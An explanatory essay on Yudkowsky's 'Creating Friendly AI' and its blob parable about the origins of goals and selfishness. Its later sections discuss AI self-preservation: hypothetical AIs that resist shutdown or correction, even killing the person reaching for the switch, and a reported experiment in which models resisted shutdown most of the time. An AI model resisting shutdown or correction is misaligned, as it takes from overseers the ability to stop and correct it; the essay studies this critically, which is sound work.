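# "The Story of a Blob": Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 parable about where goals come from

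## What is "The Story of a Blob", and what book is it part of?

"The Story of a Blob" is a four-page interlude in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length work on how to design an artificial intelligence that helps people and does not harm them. Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, was 21 when it came out. The interlude follows a primitive cell, little more than chemicals inside a membrane, whose descendants acquire by accident the ability to swim and then a reflex that turns them away from heat. Yudkowsky asks at which of these steps the cell's behavior becomes goal-oriented, long before anything in it could picture a goal. The story is about where the goals of living things come from, while most of the book is about a mind that would get its goals from its designers.

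### How the book came about

The book, CFAI for short, began as a companion piece to a long technical paper, "Coding a Transhuman AI". Yudkowsky set the paper aside in September 2000 to write the piece, which he called "Friendly AI" and expected to be small. In January 2001 he put it online unfinished, as a section of the paper, without publicizing it. He released a draft for comment on April 18. By then the section was longer than the rest of the paper. In the email announcing the draft, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), he put it at 740 kilobytes, against 360 for everything else. A month later he split the paper into *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, on how a thinking machine might work, and CFAI, on what goals it would have. Version 1.0 of CFAI appeared on June 15, 2001.

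The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky had founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, published CFAI. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the founders' mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so the book was close to a statement of the institute's whole program. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013, and later copies carry that name. In *Friendly AI now open for commentary*, a notice for the Foresight Institute, Yudkowsky presented the draft as the first specific proposal for a design that would make an AI benevolent, a topic he considered pure speculation until then.

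### The problem Yudkowsky set himself

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI systems whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. He applied the term to any system able to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, no matter how advanced it became. From the start, he ruled out keeping an AI well behaved by limiting its intelligence or giving it false beliefs, because such an AI may stop behaving well once it gets smarter.

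Yudkowsky had in mind a seed AI, a machine designed to understand, modify and improve itself. He coined the term, according to *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the website he later founded. Each improvement would make the machine better at improving itself, and Yudkowsky planned on the assumption that it would reach superintelligence in weeks or even hours. He thought a very fast climb was most likely, and argued that a designer should assume one even when in doubt. He compared this to planning a toll bridge. Someone making a cautious estimate of the bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer designing it assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, an AI that stays Friendly when it has enormous power will probably stay Friendly when it runs a city's traffic lights, though the reverse does not follow.

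If self-improvement is as fast as these assumptions imply, the first version of the AI has to reach superintelligence without an irreparable mistake, and nobody can count on being able to shut it down. Yet Yudkowsky also thought programmer error was nearly certain. The two claims are compatible only if the AI can help repair its makers' mistakes, and he divided the problem into content, acquisition and structure with this in mind.

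Yudkowsky asks in passing whether a doctor is unfriendly for giving a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has requested it with informed consent. Building an AI that answers correctly is a problem of Friendship content, building one that can learn the answer is a problem of acquisition, and building one that *wants* to learn it is a problem of structure. Yudkowsky thought acquisition was probably harder than structure in absolute terms, but he reasoned that nobody could build an AI clever enough to need Friendliness without first solving the general problem of learning. Such an AI would not automatically want to apply its learning to human ethics, so he considered structure the one part of the problem unique to Friendly AI, and he thought "endless lists of proscriptions" were no substitute for it. He suggested that, given a good enough structure, programmers could simply answer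 the AI's questions as they came up, and that even answers from gut instinct *might* be enough (his emphasis).

This is mainly an argument about where to spend effort. It does not show that anyone can build a machine that wants such a thing. Even to discuss that, Yudkowsky had to explain what wanting is, which he does in chapter 3.

### Goal-oriented behavior and goal-oriented cognition

The chapter starts with a household thermostat that turns on the air conditioning when the temperature reaches 74 degrees Fahrenheit and the heat when it reaches 72, which steers the house toward 73. Yudkowsky calls this goal-oriented behavior, which he defines as behavior that steers the world, or a piece of it, toward a single state or a describable set of states. The thermostat steers toward a set, because astronomically many arrangements of molecules fit the description "the house has a temperature of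 73". They are similar enough for that one short description to cover them all. Behavior can be goal-oriented even if it doesn't reach the goal. On a hot enough day the house may creep past 75, but the thermostat is still steering, since the house would be hotter without it.

One outward sign of such behavior, according to Yudkowsky, is the use of different actions in different circumstances to reach the same result, such as heating a house when it is cold and cooling it when it is hot. He returns to this sign when he judges the blob.

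Goal-oriented cognition requires a mind to represent both the world as it is and the world as the mind wants it to be. The mind predicts the results of its available actions and chooses one whose predicted result matches what it wants. A thermostat does none of this. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, gives the example of a thermostat whose thermometer is stuck at 67 degrees. The thermostat keeps running the heater and is never surprised, because it never predicted that the reading would rise.

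In 2001, Yudkowsky defined a goal as a piece of mental imagery in an intelligent mind. Under this definition, a thermostat has no goal. Goal-oriented behavior can therefore exist without a goal, and the blob story depends on this distinction.

A goal-oriented mind chooses its actions using a picture of the world, so what it does depends on its beliefs as much as on its desires. In Yudkowsky's example, a mind that wants a wet sponge and knows what water does puts the sponge in water. If it believes instead that fire makes sponges wet, it sets the sponge on fire. A mind that wants a burnt sponge and believes that water burns things will also put the sponge in water, so an onlooker who sees only that action cannot tell which desire led to it. A mind that watches the results can learn that it was wrong about fire and change what it does while still wanting the same thing.

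### Ends, means and some arithmetic

A supergoal is a goal that a mind values for itself. A subgoal differs in kind, because the mind values it only as a predicted means to another goal. For example, someone opens the car door to get into the car, gets in to drive to work, and drives to work to do a job that brings in money. Any two neighbors in this chain are a "child goal" and a "parent goal". These labels are relative, so getting into the car is the child of driving to work and the parent of opening the door.

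Chess shows why a mind would use subgoals. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not follow every line of play to a win or a loss, so it scored positions partly by counting pieces, even though pieces matter only as a means to winning. Yudkowsky generalizes that a mind with enough computing power could do without subgoals and judge each possible action directly by its expected effect on the supergoals. Subgoals are stored intermediate results that save work.

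In a causal goal system, events become desirable because they are predicted to lead to desirable outcomes. They stay desirable only as long as the outcome does and the prediction stands. In Yudkowsky's example, a mind rates doing A at 23.75 and not doing A at 8.94, so it chooses A. The net desirability of A is the difference, 14.81, because the mind would have had the 8.94 anyway. If the mind can't do A in one step, but an event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then E inherits 83% of 14.81, or 12.29. Later, B, a goal that A serves, drops in value to 10, and the rating of A falls with it.

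| | Before B loses value | After |
|---|---|---|
| Doing A | 23.75 | 19.00 |
| Not doing A | 8.94 | 8.94 |
| Net desirability of A | 14.81 | 10.06 |
| Desirability of E (83% chance of leading to A) | 12.29 | 8.35 |

E itself is the same in both columns and is just as likely to lead to A, but it has lost almost a third of its desirability because of a revision two links further on. The rating of A fell by only a fifth. E's loss is steeper because the alternative to A did not get any worse. As a means, E has no value of its own, in the sense that if the rating of A fell to 8.94, E would be worth nothing and the mind would have no reason to pursue it.

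Multiplying by 83% is right only if A would not happen without E. Later in the book, Yudkowsky gives the general rule that desirability passes back only to causes, and only as far as the cause raises the chance of the result. If A had a 50% chance of happening anyway, E would add 33 percentage points and be worth about 4.89. Events that are merely associated with the result gain no desirability from it. For example, a flash in the window predicts thunder, but a mind that wants a loud noise gains nothing by flashing a lamp.

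Desirability also does not always pass from a goal back through a whole chain of steps. A side street may lead onto a highway that normally leads to the office, but its only ramp may join the lanes going the other way. The side street is then not worth taking to get to the office, even though the highway is.

Yudkowsky thought that human minds work with rough feelings of more and less likely, better and worse, rather than with such figures, because tracking four significant figures would take a brain too much effort. A computer might track nineteen decimal places, but he saw no obvious reason that this would make it more intelligent.

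In chapter 5, Yudkowsky uses this scheme to make Friendliness the AI's only supergoal. Even self-improvement is a subgoal, which the AI pursues because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good. A plan that doesn't serve Friendliness never becomes desirable, so Friendliness doesn't have to overrule it. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a traffic-control AI that treats congestion as bad in itself. That AI might start running over pedestrians to keep cars moving because it has never considered that running people over is bad, rather than out of fanaticism about traffic.

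It is not obvious that people work like this. They follow rules even when the rules seem pointless, which looks like valuing a means for its own sake. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who always leaves for the airport 30 minutes early, whether or not it is necessary. Yudkowsky still counts this habit as a subgoal because following it rigidly works out better over many trips. The traveler cannot list everything that might go wrong, such as a twisted ankle in the terminal, and arriving 30 minutes early wastes only 30 minutes, while arriving 30 minutes late wastes the ticket and perhaps the day.

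Promises are a harder case. A person who is willing to break an oath in the one case in a hundred where that would make sense may lose half their resolve in the other ninety-nine, so it can be better to treat the oath as unbreakable. Yudkowsky doubted that this feature of human psychology would carry over well to AIs.

He also conceded that nobody can point to the level of the human mind where the supergoals are. They might be a person's stated philosophy, or the emotions, or pain and pleasure, depending on how one looks at it. He called the whole arrangement a "godawful mess" and blamed evolution, which builds behavior piece by piece and keeps each piece because it was once useful.

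"The Story of a Blob" comes next, after a page of formal definitions, and closes the chapter. By then the reader has a clean account of how a goal system could work, along with the admission that the human one looks quite different. The interlude goes back to a time before minds existed, to the first living thing that behaved like a thermostat. Yudkowsky opens the next chapter, "Beyond Anthropomorphism", by calling anthropomorphism "the curse of futurists". He argues that people expect every mind to share the traits of their own, including selfishness, because human minds were the only intelligent ones their ancestors dealt with.

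## What happens to the blob, and when does it begin to have a goal?

The blob never has a goal by Yudkowsky's definition, in which a goal is a piece of mental imagery. But it acquires goal-oriented behavior partway through the story, when a chance mutation makes it turn away from heat. It can already swim by then, and swimming has made it very successful, but Yudkowsky does not count swimming as goal-oriented behavior.

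### From drifting to swimming

Yudkowsky sets the story in a primordial sea, before the machinery of the modern cell existed. The blob's chemistry works best at 80 degrees Fahrenheit (about 27 Celsius). In warmer or cooler water it has more trouble using nutrients and reproducing, and if the temperature strays too far, it dies. The blob can do nothing about this, because it moves only when pushed by a current or by Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules. Many blobs freeze or burn, but the rest feed, grow and occasionally split in two, so the species survives.

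Occasionally a cosmic ray alters a molecule of a blob's genetic material, or of whatever did the same job before there were genes. Nobody chooses these changes, and most of them kill the blob or leave it sterile. Very rarely, one makes a better blob. In the story, a mutant appears whose membrane jerks each time a certain chemical reaction takes place inside it. The jerking wastes energy, so the mutant's rivals would ordinarily outbreed it, but the jerks happen to be rhythmic enough to push it through the water.

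The mutant cannot steer. Currents turn it around, and it sometimes retraces its own path for minutes. Still, it travels farther than blobs that stay put, and it reaches places with more food and fewer competitors. It reproduces there, and soon the swimmers outnumber the other blobs.

Yudkowsky says a swimmer's behavior is not goal-oriented. It swims toward a hungry crowd as readily as away from one, and it will swim straight into a volcanic vent because it has no way to stop. It isn't aiming for distance either, since it doubles back. Swimming helps the blob without steering it toward anything.

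### A test, and a machine that adds

People have credited the sun, the winds and even rocks with goals, so Yudkowsky wants a stricter standard than an observer's impression. He suggests that a formal definition would probably require a conditional response, meaning that the creature's behavior depends on something in its surroundings. The different responses would also have to converge, bringing the creature to the same state from several starting points. He does not claim that this definition is finished.

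To show how the test works, he imagines a mathematical universe where the counterpart of a blob is a small adding machine. It crawls along until it meets the number 62, adds 5 to make 67, and crawls away. An observer can conclude very little from this, because the 5 may have been random, or the machine may add 5 to everything. But if it then meets 63 and adds 4, and meets 65 and adds 2, the observer has reason to think that 67 is the goal, and can predict that the machine will add 3 when it reaches the 64 up ahead.

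The observer should use whatever else is known about the machine to infer what is happening inside it. If it has neurons, it may hold a model of the number 67 and subtract to find out how much to add, which would be a primitive kind of goal-oriented cognition. If it is as intelligent and social as a human, 67 might have religious significance. If it is as simple as the blob, the most likely explanation is that reaching 67 helped its ancestors survive or reproduce. All of these machines would pass the test, because it tests behavior.

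The swimming blob fails both parts. It does the same thing wherever it is, and it does not end up anywhere in particular.

Yudkowsky allows that there is perhaps some goal-oriented behavior in the blob's genes. Any blob that gets away from the crowd will prosper, whichever mutation took it there. It might have a streamlined shape that currents carry farther, or a shape that Brownian motion moves more easily. Many different mutations would lead to the same result, blobs living outside the crowd, and this is what biologists mean by a selection pressure. It explains why there are millions of swimmers, even though the first one was an accident. This argument relies mostly on the convergence half of the test. The conditional half is harder to find, because mutations in the story arrive at random whether or not the water is crowded, so Yudkowsky's "perhaps" seems about right.

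### The reflex against heat

The next mutation, another quirk of chemistry, makes one side of the blob contract or change shape when the temperature rises above 83 degrees. Yudkowsky considers two versions, one in which the contraction turns the blob away from the hot side and another in which it only sends the blob in a random new direction.

With either version, Yudkowsky says, the blob exhibits goal-oriented behavior, because it responds to a condition in its environment and the responses converge on cooler water. He considers the random turn on "the barest edge" of qualifying and the directed turn a much clearer case. A blob that turns at random may head into water that is just as hot. It gets away only because it is likely to keep turning while it is too warm and to swim straight once it is not. A blob that turns away from the heat responds differently depending on where the heat is,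 much as the adding machine adds a different amount to each number.

Further mutations improve the reflex by lowering the temperature that triggers it from 83 degrees to 81. The blob's descendants also acquire a reflex against cold, whose trigger rises from 72 degrees to 79. With both reflexes at their original settings, a blob could drift anywhere in an eleven-degree range without reacting. At the later settings the range is two degrees, the same as for the household thermostat at the start of the chapter, with the optimum of 80 in the middle.

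No blob contains anything that represents 80 degrees. Each one has a reaction to heat and a reaction to cold, and blobs whose reactions began at temperatures closer to 80 left more descendants. It would still be natural to say that the blob is evolving to stay at the right temperature, and Yudkowsky thinks this description is convenient and often leads to correct predictions.

### What happens at 61

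The predictions sometimes fail, and Yudkowsky goes back to the adding machine to show how. Suppose machines do better when they reach 67, and this one's ancestor was a random crawler that happened to acquire a reflex to add 4 to 63. Its descendants picked up reflexes for 60, 62, 64, 65 and 66, one at a time. Then one of these descendants encounters 61 and adds 8, which makes 69 instead of 67.

This is ordinary behavior if the machine is an adaptation-executer, which runs the particular reflexes that helped its ancestors reproduce. Its line has acquired a useful reflex for 60 and another for 62, but not yet one for 61. Nothing connects the three cases inside the machine, so success with two of them doesn't predict success with the third. The behavior is baffling only to an observer who sees the machine as a fitness-maximizer, an organism that chooses whatever would now leave the most descendants.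 A machine that could work out that 60 needs 7 and 62 needs 5 should have no trouble with 61.

A machine with a list of reflexes behaved exactly like a machine that subtracts until it reached 61. The two would behave differently again if the environment changed and 68 became the best number to reach.

| Number met | What the machine adds | Result | What it should add if 68 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
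| 60 | 7 | 67 | 8 |
| 61 | 8 | 69 | 7 |
| 62 | 5 | 67 | 6 |
| 63 | 4 | 67 | 5 |
| 64 | 3 | 67 | 4 |
| 65 | 2 | 67 | 3 |
| 66 | 1 | 67 | 2 |

Every entry in the second column is now wrong, and each needs its own lucky mutation. While these mutations accumulate, the machine will reach 68 from some numbers and 67 from others, and an observer will have trouble naming any single goal. A machine with a general subtraction mechanism would need only one mutation, to subtract from 68 instead of 67. It would then be right for every number, including those that none of its ancestors had encountered.

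### Purposes and causes

Yudkowsky describes the choice here as one between teleology and causality. A teleological explanation explains a thing by its purpose, as in "the blob turns in order to stay cool". A causal explanation gives only causes and their effects. In the blob's case, heat changed the shape of the membrane, which turned the blob, and the blob has such a membrane because its ancestors had it and survived.

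The interlude's epigraph, from Allen L. Wold's *The Eye in the Stone*, illustrates this difference. One character thinks a coveted stone caused everything that has happened, and another answers that the cause was people's desire for the stone, not the stone itself. A future state can influence the present through a mind that pictures and wants it. The blob has no mind, so the cool water ahead cannot be the reason it turns.

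Explaining evolution without any reference to purposes would take a great deal of work. Nobody could say that a trait was an "evolutionary advantage" to an adding machine. One would have to recount every addition that every ancestor made, the resources each gained by it, and every occasion on which one machine outcompeted another. Yudkowsky recommends this viewpoint only when explanation by purpose fails, and he thinks it becomes more necessary the less evolved the organism is. It is always true, because it consists only of what happened. He imagines a mutant "superblob", better than all the others, that accidentally swims into a volcanic vent and dies. In the causal history this is one more event, though it looks like a tragedy to someone who thinks of evolution as working toward better blobs.

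The same reasoning explains why adding machines don't simply evolve to subtract. Yudkowsky writes that "Genes are not permitted to plan ahead". A subtraction mechanism would save many mutations if the best number ever changed, but a future benefit can't help a gene spread today. The mechanism could still evolve if it appeared by chance and helped its first owners with the numbers they met at the time. Yudkowsky applies this to humans too. A trait's usefulness today can't explain why people have it unless the trait helped their ancestors in the same way.

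The story ends with reflexes. No blob grows a brain, pictures a temperature or redesigns itself. Yudkowsky draws no conclusion about AI from the story within the interlude.

### Where the distinction comes from

Yudkowsky credits the contrast between adaptation-executers and fitness-maximizers to a 1992 work by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology. They had made most of the argument two years earlier in *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990), where they wrote that an organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits" and objected to biologists who explained behavior by its effect on reproduction today. An animal's genes are fixed at conception, and the process that shaped them could not take later conditions into account. If the animal behaves adaptively now, it is because present conditions still resemble past ones.

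Tooby and Cosmides's best example is from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups from a very early age and later showed little sexual interest in one another. They explain this by a mechanism that reduces people's sexual interest in anyone they lived closely with in their first years. Among our ancestors those people were usually relatives, so the mechanism prevented inbreeding. In a kibbutz it ruled out suitable partners for no benefit, much as a machine might still add 4 to 63 after 68 has become the best number. Someone who assumed that people maximize their fitness would have to look for a hidden advantage, and could go on inventing possible advantages indefinitely.

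Tooby and Cosmides did not object to purposive language in itself. Physicists say that a muon "wants to decay", which is harmless as long as they remember that it is a metaphor. Tooby and Cosmides also accepted that some psychological mechanisms do seek goals, by regulating behavior until the world matches a state represented inside the organism. In their view, the error is to mistake the "goal" of evolution for the goal of the organism. The blob's lineage approaches 80 degrees over many generations, while an individual blob merely turns when it gets too hot.

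### Does it confuse how with why?

In November 2007 Yudkowsky used the phrase as the title of a blog post, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, and some readers disputed it in the comments. The most persistent, Tim Tyler, thought the phrase muddled two levels of explanation, like saying that Deep Blue doesn't maximize the value of its chess positions because it executes instructions. Deep Blue maximizes by executing instructions, he argued, and organisms likewise maximize their *expected* fitness by executing their adaptations. Their expectations may be wrong in a strange environment, but Deep Blue can misjudge a position too, and nobody concludes from this that it isn't trying to win.

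Another commenter replied that Deep Blue calculates how good its position is, whereas organisms do not calculate their fitness. People think about food, safety and mates, and many knowingly choose to have few children. This is a fair answer to the comparison with chess, but Tyler said he was describing how organisms behave and made no claim about what they consciously think.

I think Z. M. Davis gave a better reply in the same thread. Davis conceded that the two explanations are compatible, but objected that "trying to maximize expected fitness", if defined broadly enough to cover every evolved creature, fits anything such a creature could do, including suicide before having children. The phrase is then little help in predicting what the creature will do next. If it instead means that organisms explicitly try to gain fitness, it is false.

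The adding machine supports this, because its list of reflexes is more informative than Tyler's explanation. The list implies that the machine will add 8 the next time it is given 61, and that it will keep turning 63 into 67 for some time after 67 has stopped being useful. Tyler could say that at 61 the machine is still trying for 67 and is mistaken about what adding 8 will do, but he could say the same if it had added 2 or 40. His explanation is still needed because the list alone does not explain why six separate reflexes all arrive at 67, whereas the advantage of reaching 67 does. Yudkowsky uses both explanations in the story, so the objection weakens the slogan more than the interlude.

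Tyler also called the fitness-maximizer a straw man that nobody had ever believed in, which goes too far. Tooby and Cosmides open their 1990 paper with a passage by Robin Dunbar, who had suggested in 1988 that the variety of animal social systems comes from applying a single rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible, in different circumstances. They also quote Austin Hughes, who had argued in 1987 that biological explanations of widespread behavior should appeal to its current contribution to fitness.

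Tooby and Cosmides had written that a goal such as "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. Yudkowsky was closer to Tyler on this point. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, another post from 2007, he wrote that an organism born with a concept of fitness looks "quite possible in principle". Such an organism would be the living equivalent of the machine that subtracts, because it would stop eating fatty food once it learned that the food no longer helped it reproduce.

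Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made a similar argument in 2011 about a robot that fires a laser at whatever looks blue to its camera. It seems to be trying to rid the world of blue, until someone shows it a blue hologram and it shoots at the image while ignoring the projector. Alexander concluded that the robot was not minimizing anything. Yudkowsky is less strict about the blob, and counts its heat reflex as goal-oriented behavior even though there is no goal behind it.

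## How does the story support the book's claim that a designed mind need not be selfish?

The story explains selfishness by a cause that a designed mind would lack. A blob's heat reflex protects the blob that has it, because that blob is the one that survives to divide. In chapter 4 of CFAI, Yudkowsky traces human self-regard back to the days "when we were competing chemical blobs", and argues that an AI would have none unless somebody added it. This supports the claim that a designed mind need not be selfish, but an unselfish AI can still do terrible harm in pursuit of a goal that has nothing to do with itself.

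### Goals built around "I"

Yudkowsky uses "selfishness" to mean any observer-centered goal system, one built around the interests of the mind that has it. Letting twenty strangers die to save oneself is only one example. Natural selection favors such systems because it acts mainly on individuals. Care for children, relatives and trading partners fits the pattern, since it evolved where it helped the individual's own genes or prospects. Yudkowsky describes humans as the blobs' successors, players in a social network who all have goals of the same form, except that "I" refers to a different person in each.

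Yudkowsky answers the objection that any mind might put itself at the center simply because it thinks from there. He argues that a mind that valued itself for this reason should value its goal system, the part that does the valuing. Humans instead value the whole person, which is the unit that reproduces.

An AI would still know about its own parts, since many of its plans would involve them. Yudkowsky compares this to his computer, which is useful for many of his subgoals but which he doesn't value for its own sake. A young Friendly AI asked about its own welfare wouldn't know what the question referred to, and an older one would understand the question but find it no more compelling.

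Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about beliefs. Suppose four equally able people want to be chief of a tribe. The first admits to wanting the perks. The second wants to help the tribe and expects to do about as well as anyone. The third also wants to help, and honestly but wrongly expects to do far better than the rest. The fourth wants the perks and lies about being the best. The third attracts the most support, because people are good at detecting lies and the third isn't lying. Selection therefore favors people who overrate themselves. Yudkowsky thought an AI would be as likely to develop a bias in favor of some tadpole in a puddle as in favor of itself. He partly took this back, because a malfunction is more likely to make an AI value something inside itself, such as its own indicator of success, than a tadpole.

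### Punching an AI in the nose

Yudkowsky's main example is retaliation. When someone punches a human in the nose, adrenaline flows and the hands form fists before the person thinks. A young AI has no such reaction. Its attention shifts to the unexpected bad event, and it may conclude that it should not stand there next time.

An AI that knows more about people may infer that the blow was deliberate. It can then try to prevent the collision, the human's decision to punch, or the motive behind that decision. Moving out of the way no longer seems like a solution, because the fist would follow. Yudkowsky imagines the AI asking whether it should be punching itself in the nose every so often, and then asking the attacker to stop wanting it to be punched.

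Hitting back is a much less obvious idea, because it seems only to damage a human, which the AI has no reason to want. To see how it could be useful, the AI would have to understand that the attacker opposes it as a chess opponent would, and that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. It would also have to foresee that onlookers might want to destroy an AI that had punched a human. Yudkowsky concedes that a real seed AI would not need to invent retaliation, because it would have read about it on the internet, but reading about it would not create an urge to retaliate.

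The AI might not even see itself as the victim. Yudkowsky describes an AI that is being trained to control a city's traffic and knows it needs at least 512 gigabytes of memory to model congestion. Someone who hates the AI removes one gigabyte. The AI registers a setback to its traffic modeling, but has no particular reason to think the attacker was targeting "the AI" rather than the memory or the city's traffic.

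Humans have the urge to punch back because of how evolution works. Punching back is useful because it changes what other people expect, which makes future punches less likely. Yudkowsky argues that genes can't store this fact because abstract knowledge does not evolve in small steps. A reflex can evolve that way, and the instinct to retaliate is also much older than general intelligence. The adding machine ended up with a list of reflexes for a similar reason, since each one was useful by itself.

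The human instinct to retaliate is intricate. It calls for a damaging punch rather than a lethal bullet, and other instincts restrain it. Yudkowsky thinks machinery like this is no more likely to appear unplanned in source code than a pizza is to grow on a palm tree. So an AI might choose to retaliate as a subgoal, but it would not feel the need to.

This argument covers only complicated instincts, and a crude kind of self-regard could be simple enough for a programmer to add in an afternoon. Yudkowsky warns that an AI with self-valuation as its only supergoal would be selfish "like a bacterium is selfish", with none of a human's restraint. He thought adding such a goal would be reckless even for someone convinced that selfish AIs were more efficient, because turning a selfless AI into a selfish one is much easier than the reverse.

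### Would the AI give itself the instinct?

A mature seed AI could rewrite its own code to install the instinct itself, and people often told Yudkowsky that it would, because instincts are more efficient. They are for humans, whose neurons fire about 200 times a second, which is too slow to reason out a response in the middle of a fight. But a processor running at two billion ticks a second can reason out a response each time. Yudkowsky guessed that an instinct would make the AI's response 0.01% faster, or perhaps 1%, and save about a millisecond.

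If an AI rewrote itself to retaliate by reflex, it would also retaliate in some situations where reasoning would have led it not to. The AI uses its current supergoals to decide whether to rewrite itself, and the extra retaliation would work against them. An AI whose goal is smooth traffic, for example, would foresee that retaliating by reflex would sometimes make traffic worse, so it would almost certainly leave retaliation as a subgoal.

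The argument holds if the time saved is worth little compared with the damage from misplaced retaliation and the AI foresees that damage. The exact figures matter little. The same reasoning would lead an AI to protect bad supergoals as well as good ones. In Yudkowsky's chapter 5 example, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer, and it refuses correction because a corrected AI would make fewer copies. Yudkowsky's remedy was an AI that treats its supergoals as a fallible attempt to express what its programmers meant, and their later corrections as better attempts.

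### A goal system with one supergoal

Yudkowsky proposes a causal goal system in place of instincts, with Friendliness as its only supergoal. He calls such a system "cleanly causal" if it can be viewed as containing only supergoals, beliefs and decisions. A subgoal is then just a belief that one event leads to another. Such a mind would protect itself because it believed it could help more people by continuing to run, and it would have no reason to do so wherever that belief was false.

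This rules out some shortcuts for the programmers. If they want the AI to concentrate on improving itself instead of helping whoever is nearby, Yudkowsky thinks they should give it their own reason for wanting it to improve. He considers it a mistake to make self-improvement a second supergoal ranked above Friendliness.

People asked whether such an AI would be too utilitarian to be curious, since curiosity usually produces nothing useful. Yudkowsky replied with a calculation in which the programmers tell the AI that curiosity brings a huge benefit about once in a thousand tries, and the AI is 98% confident that this is true. After 947 failures in a row it is still 95% confident, and its confidence falls to 10% only after 6,086. A subgoal can therefore be as persistent as a human drive if the AI expects to fail most of the time. The same reasoning applies to other subgoals, so a belief that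 self-protection occasionally prevents a disaster could be just as persistent.

### Breeding AIs instead

Yudkowsky thought that AIs would not automatically repeat the blob's history even if people bred them instead of designing them, by copying a program with random changes and keeping the copies that score best. If people bred AIs for their skill at chess, the AIs would evolve an instinct for protecting pawns, which are often under threat, but not for protecting their own memory systems, which are never threatened. They would not evolve a desire to reproduce either, because winning is the only way to reproduce and the desire would not improve their play. Whatever supergoals they started with would collapse into winning at chess.

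The example limits what the blob story can explain. Blobs acquired protective reflexes because hot water killed blobs. Selection produces traits that meet its criterion, which in the primordial sea was survival and reproduction.

Yudkowsky still considered breeding unsafe. It erases whatever the test does not reward, and he doubted that any test could cover as many situations as the real world, so AIs bred for chess would probably not be Friendly. He thought a project would probably work out if it started with a Friendly AI, protected the goal system from mutation, tested for Friendliness as well as skill, and screened mutations early. But he judged this substantially less safe than letting an AI improve itself, and the institute had no plans to try it. He worried that others would try breeding because evolutionary methods were popular and might attract ten times as much money and hardware.

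### Omohundro's chess robot

Yudkowsky's chess players lack an instinct for self-protection, but a chess player that understands its situation may protect itself without one. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would have certain "drives", including self-protection. He illustrated this with a chess robot in a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The robot's only goal is to play and win chess. It can't play if someone turns it off, so it will try to prevent that. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro added that if a roboticist keeps trying to unplug the robot, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, because nothing in its goal counts against murder.

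The general idea is now known as instrumental convergence, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines roughly as the claim that certain goals are useful for achieving a very wide range of further goals. Yudkowsky had described one case in CFAI. He wrote that any intelligent mind living among rough equals would find alliances useful, whether it wanted to help people, build a 200-foot cheesecake or exterminate humanity. He expected this motive to last only until AIs had the power to attempt to wipe people out.

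The book's answer to arguments like Omohundro's is that a useful means is not an independent desire. Unlike an animal, which fears death whether or not its survival serves another goal, a Friendly AI would protect itself only when this served people. Even the chess robot should accept being turned off if a stronger robot would take its place and win more games.

Some evidence from AI models fits the distinction. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. But researchers at DeepMind found that resistance disappeared when they told models they were being shut down because a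 more capable system would replace them. A creature with a survival instinct should have resisted harder. The models behaved more as if the shutdown were an obstacle to finishing their task, although these results come from a single task with little at stake.

The book's answer is reassuring only if the AI's supergoals give weight to people. Yudkowsky's traffic controller, which might run over pedestrians, doesn't meet this condition if it values smooth traffic for its own sake. It isn't selfish, since it would sacrifice itself for better traffic. But if it predicts that traffic will get worse when someone turns it off, it will value staying on as a means to smooth traffic, as in any causal goal system. It would then sacrifice the person reaching for the switch, or anyone else, because that person matters no more to it than the pedestrians did.

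Omohundro's argument therefore doesn't refute the claim about selfishness, but a designer can't rely on the absence of selfishness to keep people safe. Omohundro called the drives tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and recommended building AIs with cooperative goals. Thorstad argues that an AI won't necessarily pursue self-preservation just because it is useful for one of its goals, since it may conflict with others, such as respect for human preferences. A Friendly AI has such goals by definition, while the traffic controller has none. Knowing where human selfishness came from isn't enough to determine how likely builders are to end up with either one.

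### Hibbard and the thunderstorm

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin objected to the model of intelligence behind CFAI's design. That model relies on Bayesian reasoning, in which a mind adjusts its confidence in each hypothesis as evidence arrives. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard argued that this was important but not sufficient, and that reinforcement learning was fundamental to intelligence. In reinforcement learning, a system becomes more likely to repeat whatever has brought it reward. This resembles learning from pleasure and pain, and Yudkowsky had often encountered the claim that any superintelligence would seek its own pleasure and avoid its own pain. If minds can't learn without such feelings, that claim is harder to dismiss.

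Yudkowsky answered for the institute the next day, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). He wrote that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning, and pointed to an example in chapter 5. An AI that wants a loud noise has watched a thunderstorm and is 80% confident that flashes of light cause thunder. It flashes its monitor, despite a small downside, and hears nothing. Its confidence drops to 17%. A second failure reduces it to 1%, and the expected benefit of another try no longer outweighs the downside. The AI has learned from failure without anything like pain or frustration.

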